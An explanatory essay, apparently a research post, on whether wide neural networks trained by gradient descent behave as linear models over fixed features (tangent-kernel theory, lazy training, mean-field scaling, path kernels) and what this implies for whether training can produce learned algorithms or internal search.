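# Does gradient descent search only functions that are linear in features, and can it then find algorithms?

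## What “linear in features” means and how the argument runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the difference between the function's outputs and known answers. Starting in 2018, theorists proved that training an extremely wide network reduces to fitting a linear model, which is a sum of fixed functions, each multiplied by an adjustable constant.

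Some people conclude from those theorems that training cannot find loops, programs or internal search. They reason that if training only reweights a fixed list of features, it searches a narrow space of functions that doesn't include these. The conclusion matters to AI safety because *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) warns that a trained network might itself be an optimiser, searching through possible plans for those that score well on some objective. If training cannot find such a process, there is much less reason for that worry. Whether the theorems support this conclusion depends on what “linear in features” means, and people use the phrase in at least three different ways.

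### Networks, gradient descent and kernels

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Without the nonlinearity, each layer would be a matrix multiplication. A series of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one, so the network could compute only linear functions of its input, however deep it was.

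Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. In practice people estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), and many use a variant such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

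A feature is a function of the input whose value a model can weight and add up. For the price of a flat, the features might be the floor area, the square of the floor area and the logarithm of the distance to the nearest station. A fixed-feature model takes such a list as given and learns only the weights on it:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

The graph of such a model can curve as much as its features do, but learning its weights is still a linear problem. For squared error, a computer can solve it directly as a system of linear equations.

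Kernels enter because there is another way to write the same model. Collect the feature values of an input into one vector φ(x), and define K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), the inner product of two such vectors. K is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are by the lights of the chosen features. Now start gradient descent from w = 0. Each step adds to w some combination of the vectors φ(x₁), φ(x₂), … that belong to the training examples, because the gradient of the model's output on an example, taken with respect to w, is that example's feature vector. So w never leaves the span of those vectors, and the trained model has the form f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼK(x, xⱼ). It answers a new question by consulting its similarity to old ones, and nothing in training alters what counts as similar. (When the features are the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights, K is the tangent kernel, on which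 the theory of very wide networks rests.)

A feedforward network sends its input through the layers once, and each layer has its own weights, so depth limits how many operations can follow one another, whatever the input. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same operation to a stored state. This recurrent computation lets one set of weights serve for a thousand steps as well as for three. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, fall somewhere in between. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, but in parallel, and within one pass no layer receives its own earlier output, so each sequential step needs its own layer. When a language model writes a text piece by piece, though, it takes each piece back in as input, which creates a kind of loop.

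### What a network can represent, what training reaches, what it favours

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. Large networks can represent an enormous set of functions, but this set tells us little about what they learn, because training sets the weights. Training starts at a random point and follows the gradient for a finite time on a finite number of examples. The functions it reaches in practice make up the effective hypothesis class, which may be far smaller. Even among reachable functions that fit the training data equally well, training ends at some much more often than at others. Researchers call this inductive bias. In *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, Quintin uses the term for the various factors that incline a training process towards some types of model over others, and points out that they determine how a model generalises whenever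 the data are consistent with more than one way of generalising.

Training can steer a network away from functions that it is able to represent. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as “some number of a's, then the same number of b's”. The architectures could express perfect symbolic solutions, but training with the standard penalties on the size of the weights, or with no penalty, failed to converge to those solutions and pushed the networks away from them. This does not show that gradient descent itself is to blame, since the paper argues that the choice of penalty plays the crucial role.

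Activation functions matter in a similar way. Neural networks are often said to have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit data with relatively simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from findings that trace this bias to ReLU. They learned new activation functions that favour more complex functions, and these did better on several kinds of task where networks have struggled, such as tabular data and regression. So at least part of the simplicity bias comes from the common choice of ReLU, rather than from training in general.

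In the discussion under the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, the post's author separates two claims: that every function occupying a large share of the space of possible weights is simple, and that every simple function occupies a large share. The mathematical proofs people cite support only the first claim, which the author notes is compatible with an extremely limited set of learnable functions. For example, it would hold for a learner that could fit only straight lines. So a preference for simple functions doesn't establish whether training will find the short program, if there is one.

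### Three senses of “linear in features”

Take the function

f = a·sin(x) + b·cos(y).

In the function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), x and y are inputs, a and b are weights, and sin(x) and cos(y) are the features. With a = 2, b = 3, x = π/2 and y = 0, the value is 5. Doubling both weights gives 10, but doubling both inputs instead gives 3, because sin(π) is zero. The function is therefore linear in its weights and nonlinear in its inputs. The claim that a neural network is “nearly linear” is also about its weights, so the network's many nonlinear activation functions don't contradict it. Much of the confusion about neural networks comes from reading this as a claim about the inputs.

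A model is **linear in the weights** when its output changes in proportion to the change in weights. The example has this property everywhere. Real networks don't, since they also have weights inside the nonlinear parts, as if the formula read a·sin(cx) and training could adjust c. Changing c changes the feature itself. But if c moves only a tiny distance from its starting value, the output changes almost in proportion, just as a short stretch of any smooth curve is close to straight. The theorems on wide networks use this approximation. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that in the limit of infinite width, the learning dynamics are those of a linear model, the network's first-order Taylor expansion around its initial weights. As Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) put the premise of the method, gradient descent on the network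 behaves like gradient descent on a linear regression with a fixed feature representation. Here “fixed” means that random initialisation supplies the features and training adjusts only how much each one contributes.

**A weighted sum over selected features.** If the features can be any functions, not just ones present before training, then it is empty to say that a trained network computes a weighted sum of features, because every function does. For example, a chess engine g is linear in features if φ₁ = g and w₁ = 1, since then g = w₁φ₁. The same problem arises with less contrived features. The last layer of an ordinary MLP computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, so every such network is linear in those outputs, even if the earlier layers use a sorting algorithm to compute them.

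The claim that a function is linear in features could be false only if the features or the weights are restricted. One can require the features to be fixed in advance or to come from a stated class, such as functions that a small random circuit computes. One can also limit how many weights are nonzero or the total size of the weights. These restrictions yield different claims with different evidence for and against them, so an argument that switches from one to another is missing a step.

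The third sense, **linear representation**, concerns what goes on inside a network after training. When a network processes an input, the outputs of the units in a layer form a vector, called the layer's activations. A linear representation is a concept encoded as a direction in the space of these vectors, so that moving the activations forward or back along it makes the concept more or less present. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, argues that networks encode most of what they represent this way. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, but there is a lot of it. In image generators, people have found directions for “wearing sunglasses” and “long hair” and can move along them to get recognisable intermediate pictures. A linear classifier applied to activations (a linear probe) recovers a fair amount of information about the input. Editing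 methods that amount to pushing one direction in the weights change a model's behaviour roughly as intended. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image model, successfully blend whole models by averaging their weights. Averaging snapshots from a single training run even gives a better model than any one snapshot.

Readers of the post asked what was supposed to be linear in what. One called the circumstantial evidence a non sequitur and proposed testing linearity directly by comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y) on ordinary images. Millidge replied that the input-output mapping is clearly nonlinear and that he had never claimed otherwise. In his picture, a nonlinear encoder turns the input into an internal vector z, a nonlinear decoder turns z into the output, and adding or scaling vectors in the internal space between them gives sensible results. Another commenter listed evidence against even that,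 including work showing that some concept encodings have nonlinear components which linear methods miss. Millidge responded with a guess of perhaps 90% linear, which he called completely uncalibrated. He also worried that people perceive only the linear part of what networks do and mistake the rest for noise, in which case the evidence is an artefact of the methods used to gather it.

Linear representations tell us less about linearity in the weights than the shared word suggests, and they are partly evidence against it. If a network stays in the infinite-width regime, the functions that its individual units compute do not change during training. Any car detector would then have to exist in the random starting network, which *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* calls extremely unlikely for functions of any complexity. So if training created the sunglasses direction, the network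 did feature learning (its internal features changed to suit the task), and a fixed-feature model of it is wrong. This inference is not certain, because a linear probe can sometimes read a concept off a large enough collection of random features. John Wentworth also objected in the comments there that combinations of many units might shift even where no single unit does. The post's author agreed that some combinations do, but maintained that almost all do not. Still, finding meaningful directions in trained networks is poor evidence that the features stayed fixed. Millidge lists theory of the tangent-kernel kind among his possible explanations, and in the comments he agrees that it is bad in its specifics, though useful at a very coarse level.

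(A fourth sense turns up now and then, linearity in the raw inputs. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for well-behaved input distributions, a simple model of the inputs can mimic the early training of a two-layer network, and that this model is linear in the inputs when only the first layer trains. That is a result about how training begins. The idea behind it is that networks learn simple functions first and build up complexity later.)

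### The argument in four steps

With the senses apart, the argument against learned algorithms goes like this:

1. Wide networks trained by gradient descent approximate linear models over features.
2. Fits of this kind spread their weight over a great many simple features, instead of relying on one complicated feature that gets the answer right.
3. Loops and programs are not sums of this kind.
4. So training rarely produces learned algorithms, and in particular it rarely produces learned search, a process inside the network that generates options, evaluates them and picks one.

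The complete argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from people who were mostly working on other questions, and none of them combines all four.

**Step 1** is stated clearly and informally in the comments under Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later in training begins to get new ones right. A commenter who signs as dsj offered a toy explanation. Suppose a linear model has 101 weights, all starting at zero. Setting the first hundred to 1 and the last to 0 fits the data by memory, with one weight for each example. Setting only the last weight to 1 fits the data by a general rule. Plain gradient descent moves mostly towards the general rule, because the loss falls faster in that direction, and ends with 100/101 of the rule and 1/101 of the memorised answers. Adam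 moves every weight at the same speed, so it first reaches an equal mix of the two. dsj proposed that a penalty on large weights then moves the model gradually to the general rule, which would explain the delayed generalisation. In January 2023 dsj withdrew this explanation after noticing that Adam's rescaling makes the pressure on all the weights the same.

The part of the argument that survived is a remark dsj made in its defence. Another commenter had objected that the weights in a deep network multiply one another, so training need not resemble the linear toy example. dsj answered that there is theory and evidence that the large networks now in use are effectively approximately linear in their weights, though not in their inputs, because the weights move so little in total during training that the multiplicative effects are very small. The other commenter replied that attention, gating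 and short-term memory all require the network to multiply one internal quantity by another, which should break the approximation. dsj said that it doesn't necessarily, because a sufficiently wide MLP can learn to multiply numbers while remaining linear in its weights. On this view, the nonlinear features are all present from the start, and training finds the right linear combination of them.

This reply rightly focuses on whether the network is close to linear over the range in which the weights actually move. That is an empirical question, and dsj treated it as one, claiming no confidence either way about transformers and suspecting that the proof fails for Adam. Damian and colleagues are more critical. They say that the method often requires unrealistic settings, such as very small learning rates, large initial weights or very wide networks, and that these settings stop the features from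 evolving. On the other side, a commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports that kernel versions of networks generally do worse than the originals, “but not by a lot”, and adds that people have mostly tried them on problems that weren't very hard.

**Step 2** comes from Vivek Hebbar (2023), in *Infinite-width MLPs as an “ensemble prior”*. Hebbar treats an infinitely wide MLP as a regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer, with the hidden weights frozen at their random initial values. (The general theory lets the weights in every layer change slightly and uses gradients as the features, but those features are also fixed.) If the network is deep enough, some of those random units will happen to compute something very intelligent. Will the regression use them?

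Hebbar's model has d training examples with labels +1 or −1 and a huge number of features. A small proportion p of the features are perfect, meaning they match every label, and the rest are coin flips. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each feature weight in proportion to its inner product with the labels. If d is 100, a perfect feature has inner product 100 with the labels, while a coin-flip feature typically has about 10, positive or negative. The perfect feature therefore gets ten times the weight, and each unit of that weight contributes ten times as much to fitting the labels, so one perfect feature contributes as much as a hundred random ones. But if there are more than a hundred random features for every perfect one, the random features together contribute more. In general, the perfect features contribute more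 only if p·d > 1 − p, which for small p means roughly p > 1/d.

If features become rarer as they become more complex, with p = 2^(−C) for a feature of complexity C, then the perfect features prevail only when d > 2^C, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with complexity. A trillion examples would be enough for features of about 40 bits. Hebbar contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs and needs data only in proportion to the program's length. The wide network instead relies on a broad ensemble of features, each of which may be a poor predictor on its own.

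The same arithmetic gives the opposite result in dsj's toy example. There, the single general feature gets nearly all the credit because it has only a hundred rivals, each of which affects just one training example. In Hebbar's example, the rivals are practically unlimited. So linearity in the weights does not by itself imply that weight spreads over many simple features. That depends on which features are available and how many there are of each kind. Hebbar's conclusion about complex algorithms also depends on the formula p = 2^(−C), which he says he pulled out of thin air as a natural assumption. He does report some supporting evidence. When he fitted small MLPs to datasets of four points in the plane, the solutions were varied and jagged, but as he widened the networks, the solutions grew smoother and more alike from run to run. Still, he regards the whole thing as mostly a mathematical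 curiosity, and thinks a different initialisation or a different penalty on the weights would probably fix it.

People tend to leave **Step 3** unstated. The intuition is that program-like computation, roughly computation from reusable steps that act on each other's results, seems different from a weighted sum of features. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, divides one by the other, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the remainder in place of the larger number. Each step needs the result of the step before, and the number of steps depends on the numbers. In a weighted sum, no feature uses another's output. A related worry is that a feedforward network needs a separate layer with its own weights for every turn of a loop, so it can't represent the loop compactly, and gradient descent would have to find the same operation separately in each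 layer.

Whether step 3 is true depends on the features. If any function can be a feature, Euclid's algorithm can be one, and the sum needs only that term. If the features are the units of a random deep network, some of them already chain several operations, though nobody chose those operations for the task. The step is convincing only if the features are simple and stay fixed. It therefore needs step 1's linearity in the weights, with fixed features. Linear representations are not enough, because a direction in activation space may result from any amount of computation. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025), a position paper, argues that deep networks succeed because most functions of practical interest are compositions of a few constituent functions, each depending on only a handful of the inputs, and deep networks can exploit this structure. If that is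 right, describing networks as flat sums leaves out the composition they are good at.

Some defences of **Step 4** don't mention linearity. Ivan Vendrov (2022) gives one in *Inner search processes are not compute efficient*, a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Vendrov grants that human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and that this program is often a search. But he says gradient descent tunes a massively parallel computation with perhaps fifty serial steps and a fixed budget of arithmetic and memory, and doesn't favour shorter programs. He argues that search uses computation that could have improved the policy directly, so training is likely to produce a diffuse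 bundle of heuristics instead. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where a network may well learn to search. His conclusion also covers only search in the narrow sense of evaluating many candidates and returning the best, so a network could still learn to steer towards a goal as a thermostat does.

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, makes the bolder claim that there were technical reasons for genes to build explicit optimisation algorithms into human brains, and that similar technical reasons make such an outcome senseless in neural networks.

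Millidge gives a more general reason to think that training can find only a limited range of functions. In another piece, which he labels highly speculative, he suggests that SGD is a weak optimiser that makes progress only on smooth, low-frequency, nearly convex problems, and that the representations we find in networks look linear because SGD could not have found any others. He proposes that a large network contains a vast number of overlapping subsets of weights. The loss landscape is too rough for SGD to make progress in almost all of them, but in a few it is nearly convex by luck. Training improves those few, while the rest contribute random noise that averages out. This would explain why many of a trained network's units can be deleted with little harm, and it predicts that the main directions of weight change should stay roughly the same throughout training.

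This is suggestive support for step 4 at best. Millidge concedes that SGD can probably handle non-convex problems decently well, and that trained networks may hold a mixture of linear and nonlinear representations, of which we now see only the linear part. He does not conclude that networks contain no algorithms. He is excited that linear methods might be enough to understand and control them. A smooth function can also be computed by an algorithm, since smoothness is a property of the function and not of how it is computed.

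In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) takes the opposite view to step 4. He proposes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. One of his two detailed cases is grokking, the phenomenon that had prompted dsj to call large networks effectively linear. Both descriptions could be right about the same network at different times. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues analyse modular addition, the task on which researchers first observed grokking. They find that the kernel description holds approximately early in training but eventually stops applying to the network.

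## Why very wide networks become linear in their weights

Step 1 of the argument holds only if training changes a network's output a lot while barely changing each weight. This can happen in a very wide network, and we can explain why using only the chain rule and how sums grow with the number of terms.

### The tangent kernel

Suppose a network starts with weights θ₀. Its first-order Taylor expansion around them is

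f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term is the output of the random network before any training. In the second term, ∇f(x; θ₀) is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how strongly the output on x responds to that weight. These numbers stay the same throughout training, so they are fixed features, and the changes in the weights are the constants that multiply them.

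The kernel that belongs to these features is the tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced to describe training. It measures how much a small training step on x′ moves the output on x. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the output on x where it was.

To see how the kernel governs training, take squared error, L = ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and let the steps of gradient descent become so small that the weights move continuously. The weights then change at the rate −∇L, which is −Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) times that, so

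df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for any differentiable network, narrow or wide. The kernel has a subscript t because it depends on the gradients, which change with the weights as the network trains. Because the kernel changes, in general nobody can solve the equation on paper.

If the kernel stays constant, the equation becomes de/dt = −Ke, where e is the list of errors on the training examples and K is the table of kernel values between them. The solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0), so the errors split into independent components that each shrink at their own rate. For example, with two training inputs that each have similarity 2 to themselves and 1 to each other, the part of the error that both share shrinks as exp(−3t), and the part in which they differ shrinks as exp(−t). At t = 1, about 5% of the shared part and 37% of the differing part remain. Jacot and colleagues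 suggest that stopping training early can help because the slow components are often the noisy ones.

For an input outside the training set, the prediction at the end of training is

f(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)],

where X stands for all the training inputs and f₀ for the untrained network. The first part is ordinary kernel regression. The part in brackets is left over from the random start. It vanishes on the training examples but not elsewhere, so two networks that fit the same data perfectly can still disagree about new inputs.

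### Why small movements add up

It remains to explain why the kernel of a wide network would stay constant. Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where σ is the activation function. Let each aⱼ be +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed, and let training change only the vectors wⱼ, whose entries start as random numbers of typical size 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a reasonable size. A sum of m terms with random signs grows only like √m, because most of the terms cancel, and dividing by √m compensates for that growth.

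The gradient of the output with respect to wⱼ is (1/√m)aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x, so each unit moves by about 1/√m in a step that reduces the error by a fixed fraction. The unit's contribution to the output is also scaled by 1/√m, so it changes by about 1/m. These changes don't cancel as the initial contributions did. To raise the output, a unit with aⱼ = +1 moves so as to increase σ, and a unit with aⱼ = −1 moves so as to decrease it. All m changes therefore have the same sign, and their sum is of order one.

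For example, suppose σ is ReLU, x has length 1, and the output on x should rise by 1. About half the units are active on x, meaning that wⱼ·x is positive, and only those receive a gradient. For the linear approximation to predict this rise, each active unit has to move by 2/√m along x, which is 0.2 when m = 100 and 0.02 when m = 10,000. The vector of all the weights moves a distance of √2 in both cases.

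The approximation is inaccurate where units switch off. If an active unit with aⱼ = −1 starts with wⱼ·x = 0.1 and that value falls by 0.2, the unit reaches zero halfway and stops contributing. In the network with 100 units, about 4% of the units switch off, and the output rises by 0.96 on average instead of 1. In the network with 10,000 units, about 0.4% switch off, and the output rises by 0.996, so a hundred times as many units makes the error ten times smaller. The features also barely change, because nearly every unit still responds to the same inputs.

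Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022) show in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks Is an Emerging Property* that this happens more generally when many small models are added together, whether or not they are neurons. They consider a model made of m smaller models, each with its own weights, whose outputs are summed and divided by √m. No small model may dominate the others, and each must have limited curvature, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance its weights move. They prove that within a distance R of the starting weights, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion is at most βR²/(2√m).

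The proof relies on the small models sharing no weights. The curvature of the whole is therefore a sum of separate pieces, each of which depends only on how far one model's weights have moved. The squared distances add up to at most R² however many models there are, while the factor 1/√m shrinks as m grows. In a deep network, the units of a layer share the weights of the layers below, so the argument doesn't apply directly. Liu and colleagues address this by showing that as the layers widen, the gradients of units in the same layer become perpendicular to one another, which makes the units behave as if they were independent.

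This theorem requires little of the small models, which matters for learned algorithms. The small models must be smooth, but each could contain many layers or a loop, and the assembled model would still be nearly linear in its weights. The linearity comes from combining many small models that each change only a little, however complicated they are.

### What the theorems cover

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network of any fixed depth widen, its tangent kernel at random initialization converges to a single kernel. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights, and one can compute it layer by layer. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed period of training. They remark that although the change in each hidden unit's activity shrinks with width, the changes together are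 large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. So John Wentworth was right that combinations of units can shift where single units don't. But the combination that matters here is the one the output layer already computes, and the similarities between inputs stay fixed.

Their experiments show that the kernel changes less during training in wider networks. They trained networks of depth 4 for 200 steps and compared the kernel before and after. It visibly grew at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. They also used images of handwritten digits to set up a task where the theory predicts that the network's function will move in a straight line towards the target, and wider networks did stay closer to that line. Narrower networks unexpectedly converged faster, perhaps because a growing kernel acts like a growing learning rate.

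Lee and colleagues added a result about the weights themselves. For squared error and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between the real network and its linearised version stays of order 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width. This requires all the limiting kernel's eigenvalues on the training inputs to be positive, which means the inputs are distinguishable under the kernel. They then trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digit images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The kernel's change also fell at close to 1/n, faster than the theorem guarantees.

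They also found good agreement outside the theorem's assumptions, for example in a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with small batches and momentum. But at a given width, the error of the linear approximation grew with dataset size, and it could grow much larger late in training with the cross-entropy loss normally used for classification. A network that is nearly linear when trained on a few hundred examples may therefore need to be wider to stay nearly linear on a few million.

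### The scaling decides whether features move

The argument so far used the factor 1/√m. If we instead use 1/m and multiply the learning rate by m to compensate, the gradient for each unit shrinks to about 1/m, but the larger learning rate cancels this, so each unit moves by an amount of order one. The output again changes by an amount of order one, because each of the m units contributes about 1/m, but now each unit has to move this far however wide the network is. In the step that would raise the output by 1 according to the linear approximation, each active unit moves by 2, about twice the typical size of wⱼ·x at the start. The table compares the cases, averaged over random starting weights.

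| | 1/√m, m = 100 | 1/√m, m = 10,000 | 1/m, either width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance each active unit moves | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Share of all units that switch off | 4% | 0.4% | 24% |
| Actual rise in the output (linear prediction: 1) | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.70 |

With the factor 1/m, adding units doesn't improve the linear approximation. Training still changes which inputs the units respond to, so the network learns features even at infinite width. Theorists call this the mean-field limit.

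Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the case where the weights hardly move and the model follows its linearised version until the end. They argue that lazy training is a matter of scale and that width is only one way of getting there. Their test compares how curved the model is with how steep it is. For squared error, training is lazy when

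κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much less than 1. The ratio measures how much the gradient changes over the distance that the weights must travel to remove the error.

Suppose a model starts with an output of zero, and we multiply its output by a large number α. Both derivatives grow by a factor of α, but the first derivative is squared in κ, so κ falls as 1/α. This makes almost any smooth model lazy. For example, the model f = α(w² − 1) has a single weight, which starts at w = 1, and has to reach an output of 1. With α = 1, the linear approximation gives w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25. With α = 100, it gives w = 1.005, where the true output is 1.0025, so the model is lazy without being wide.

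For a two-layer network with output factor α(m), Chizat and colleagues show that κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). If α(m) = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens. If α(m) = 1/m, the second term equals 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. The size of the initial weights also matters, because enlarging the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms enlarges its output. In one of their experiments, a small network was trained to match the output of another with three hidden units. When its initial weights were small, its units turned until they pointed in the same directions as those three. With large initial weights, the units hardly moved, and the network fitted the training data but did worse on new data. Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, adds that the relative size of the two layers' weights also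 matters, and describes lazy training and feature learning as the ends of a spectrum.

At infinite width, however, the usual ways of scaling a network lead either to training with a fixed kernel or to features that change, with nothing in between. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every scheme in which the multiplier on each layer, the spread of its initial weights and the learning rate are powers of the width n. They excluded schemes in which the network's activity or output grows without bound as the network widens, and schemes in which the output never changes. For each remaining scheme, the powers determine an exponent r, and training changes the last hidden layer's activity by about n⁻ʳ. If r is greater than zero, as in the 1/√m scaling, where r = ½, this change vanishes as the network widens, and training becomes gradient descent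 with a fixed kernel. If r is zero, as in the mean-field scaling, the features change and no fixed kernel describes the training.

A network with the standard initialisation behaves like a kernel method when it is very wide. Its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width, to keep the output from diverging, and at that rate the features stop changing as n grows. Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, in which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. They computed its infinite-width limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit.

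Their theorem is about MLPs with particular smooth activation functions, trained by SGD for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. They point out that it doesn't rule out feature learning in a standard network of finite width. Adam changes part of the result, as dsj suspected it might. According to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a later paper in the same series, there are still two cases for networks trained with such optimisers, one with feature learning and one without, but the second is no longer gradient descent with a kernel. The paper calls this the operator regime, in which the network's function can evolve nonlinearly.

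These results weaken step 1 as people usually state it. "Wide networks are linear in their weights" is true under one family of scalings and false under another, and an engineer can choose between them. To judge whether a wide network is close to linear, we therefore need to know its scaling or measure how far its features move. Chizat and colleagues claim that wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit, but that is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the theorems.

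### Depth and loops

In the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, the number of layers stays fixed while the width goes to infinity. The fixed depth matters because random variation accumulates across layers. Without its nonlinearity, a random layer of m units multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/m. Across L layers the factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the product varies by roughly √(2L/m) from one random network to the next.

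With 100 units per layer and 3 layers, that is about 0.24. With 100 layers it is about 1.4, or a factor of four in the squared length. The tangent kernel is built from such lengths, so a network as deep as it is wide has no single predictable kernel to converge to. If each of the 100 layers has 10,000 units, the figure drops to 0.14. This part of the result therefore depends on the depth relative to the width. A 100-layer network can be close to the limit, but it has to be much wider than a 3-layer one.

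Recurrent networks raise the same issue, since a recurrent network that runs for T steps is like a T-layer network whose layers share their weights. A simple one updates its state by

sₜ = σ(Wsₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ)

and reads the answer from the last state. The matrix W is the same at every step. One might expect this to break the linear approximation, because the independent small models have gone. But Yang and Hu report that earlier papers in their series proved the tangent-kernel limit across architectures, and Alemohammad and colleagues worked it out for recurrent networks in particular. For a given number of steps, a wide enough recurrent network also becomes linear in its weights.

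Becoming linear in its weights (step 1) does not by itself remove the loop from a recurrent network's forward pass. The features of the linearised network are the derivatives of its output with respect to W, U and the output weights. Computing them for a sequence of length T requires running the network through all T steps and then applying the chain rule back through them, so the features still contain the loop. The kernel can even compare sequences of different lengths, because the list of weights is the same for every length.

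In the infinite-width limit, a linearised recurrent network can still repeat an operation a thousand times, but training can't change which operation it repeats. The random starting weights determine what each step does, and training only changes how the results are combined. That may be enough to support the argument against learned algorithms, if random loops turn out to be hard to combine into useful ones.

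The condition "for a given number of steps" also matters, because a weight change that is negligible in a short loop can have an enormous effect in a long one. Suppose a loop multiplies a number by w at every step, and training moves w from 1 to 1.01. After 3 steps, the loop has multiplied its input by 1.0303, and the linear approximation gives 1.03. After 1,000 steps, the true factor is about 21,000, but the linear approximation gives 11. At realistic widths, the linear theory should therefore be least likely to hold for networks with long loops.

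### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Pedro Domingos has made the much broader claim that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, whatever its width. A kernel machine is a model of the form Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), like the trained fixed-feature models described earlier. If every trained network had this form, step 1 might seem to hold for all of them, making the discussion of scaling irrelevant.

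The basis for the claim is the exact equation from the start of this section. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(fₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)dt.

The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) is the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over training. The trained network equals f₀(x) − Σᵢ cᵢ(x)P(x, xᵢ), where cᵢ(x) is an average of the error on example i during training. This is only approximate for real gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size. The mathematics is correct, but the result differs from an ordinary kernel machine in two ways.

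One difference from an ordinary kernel machine is that the coefficients depend on x. The average in cᵢ(x) gives more weight to the times in training when Kₜ(x, xᵢ) was large, and those times differ from one input to another. An ordinary kernel machine has a single coefficient for each example, the same for all inputs, and this is much of what makes it restrictive.

The other difference matters more here. An ordinary kernel is fixed before training, so it defines a class of functions in advance, and one can ask what the class leaves out. The path kernel comes into existence only through training. It depends on the labels, and it absorbs whatever the network has learned. A very small network is enough to see this. Let f(x) = a(w·x), where x has two coordinates, and start from a = 1 and w = (0, 0). The tangent kernel of this network is

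K(x, x′) = a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

At the start of training, the kernel equals x·x′, which treats both coordinates alike. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the correct answer is √2 times the first coordinate, training ends at w = (1, 0) and a = √2, and the kernel becomes 2(x·x′) + x₁x′₁. The added term x₁x′₁ contains the feature the network learned, the first coordinate. As a result, the similarity of (1, 0) to itself triples, while that of (0, 1) to itself doubles.

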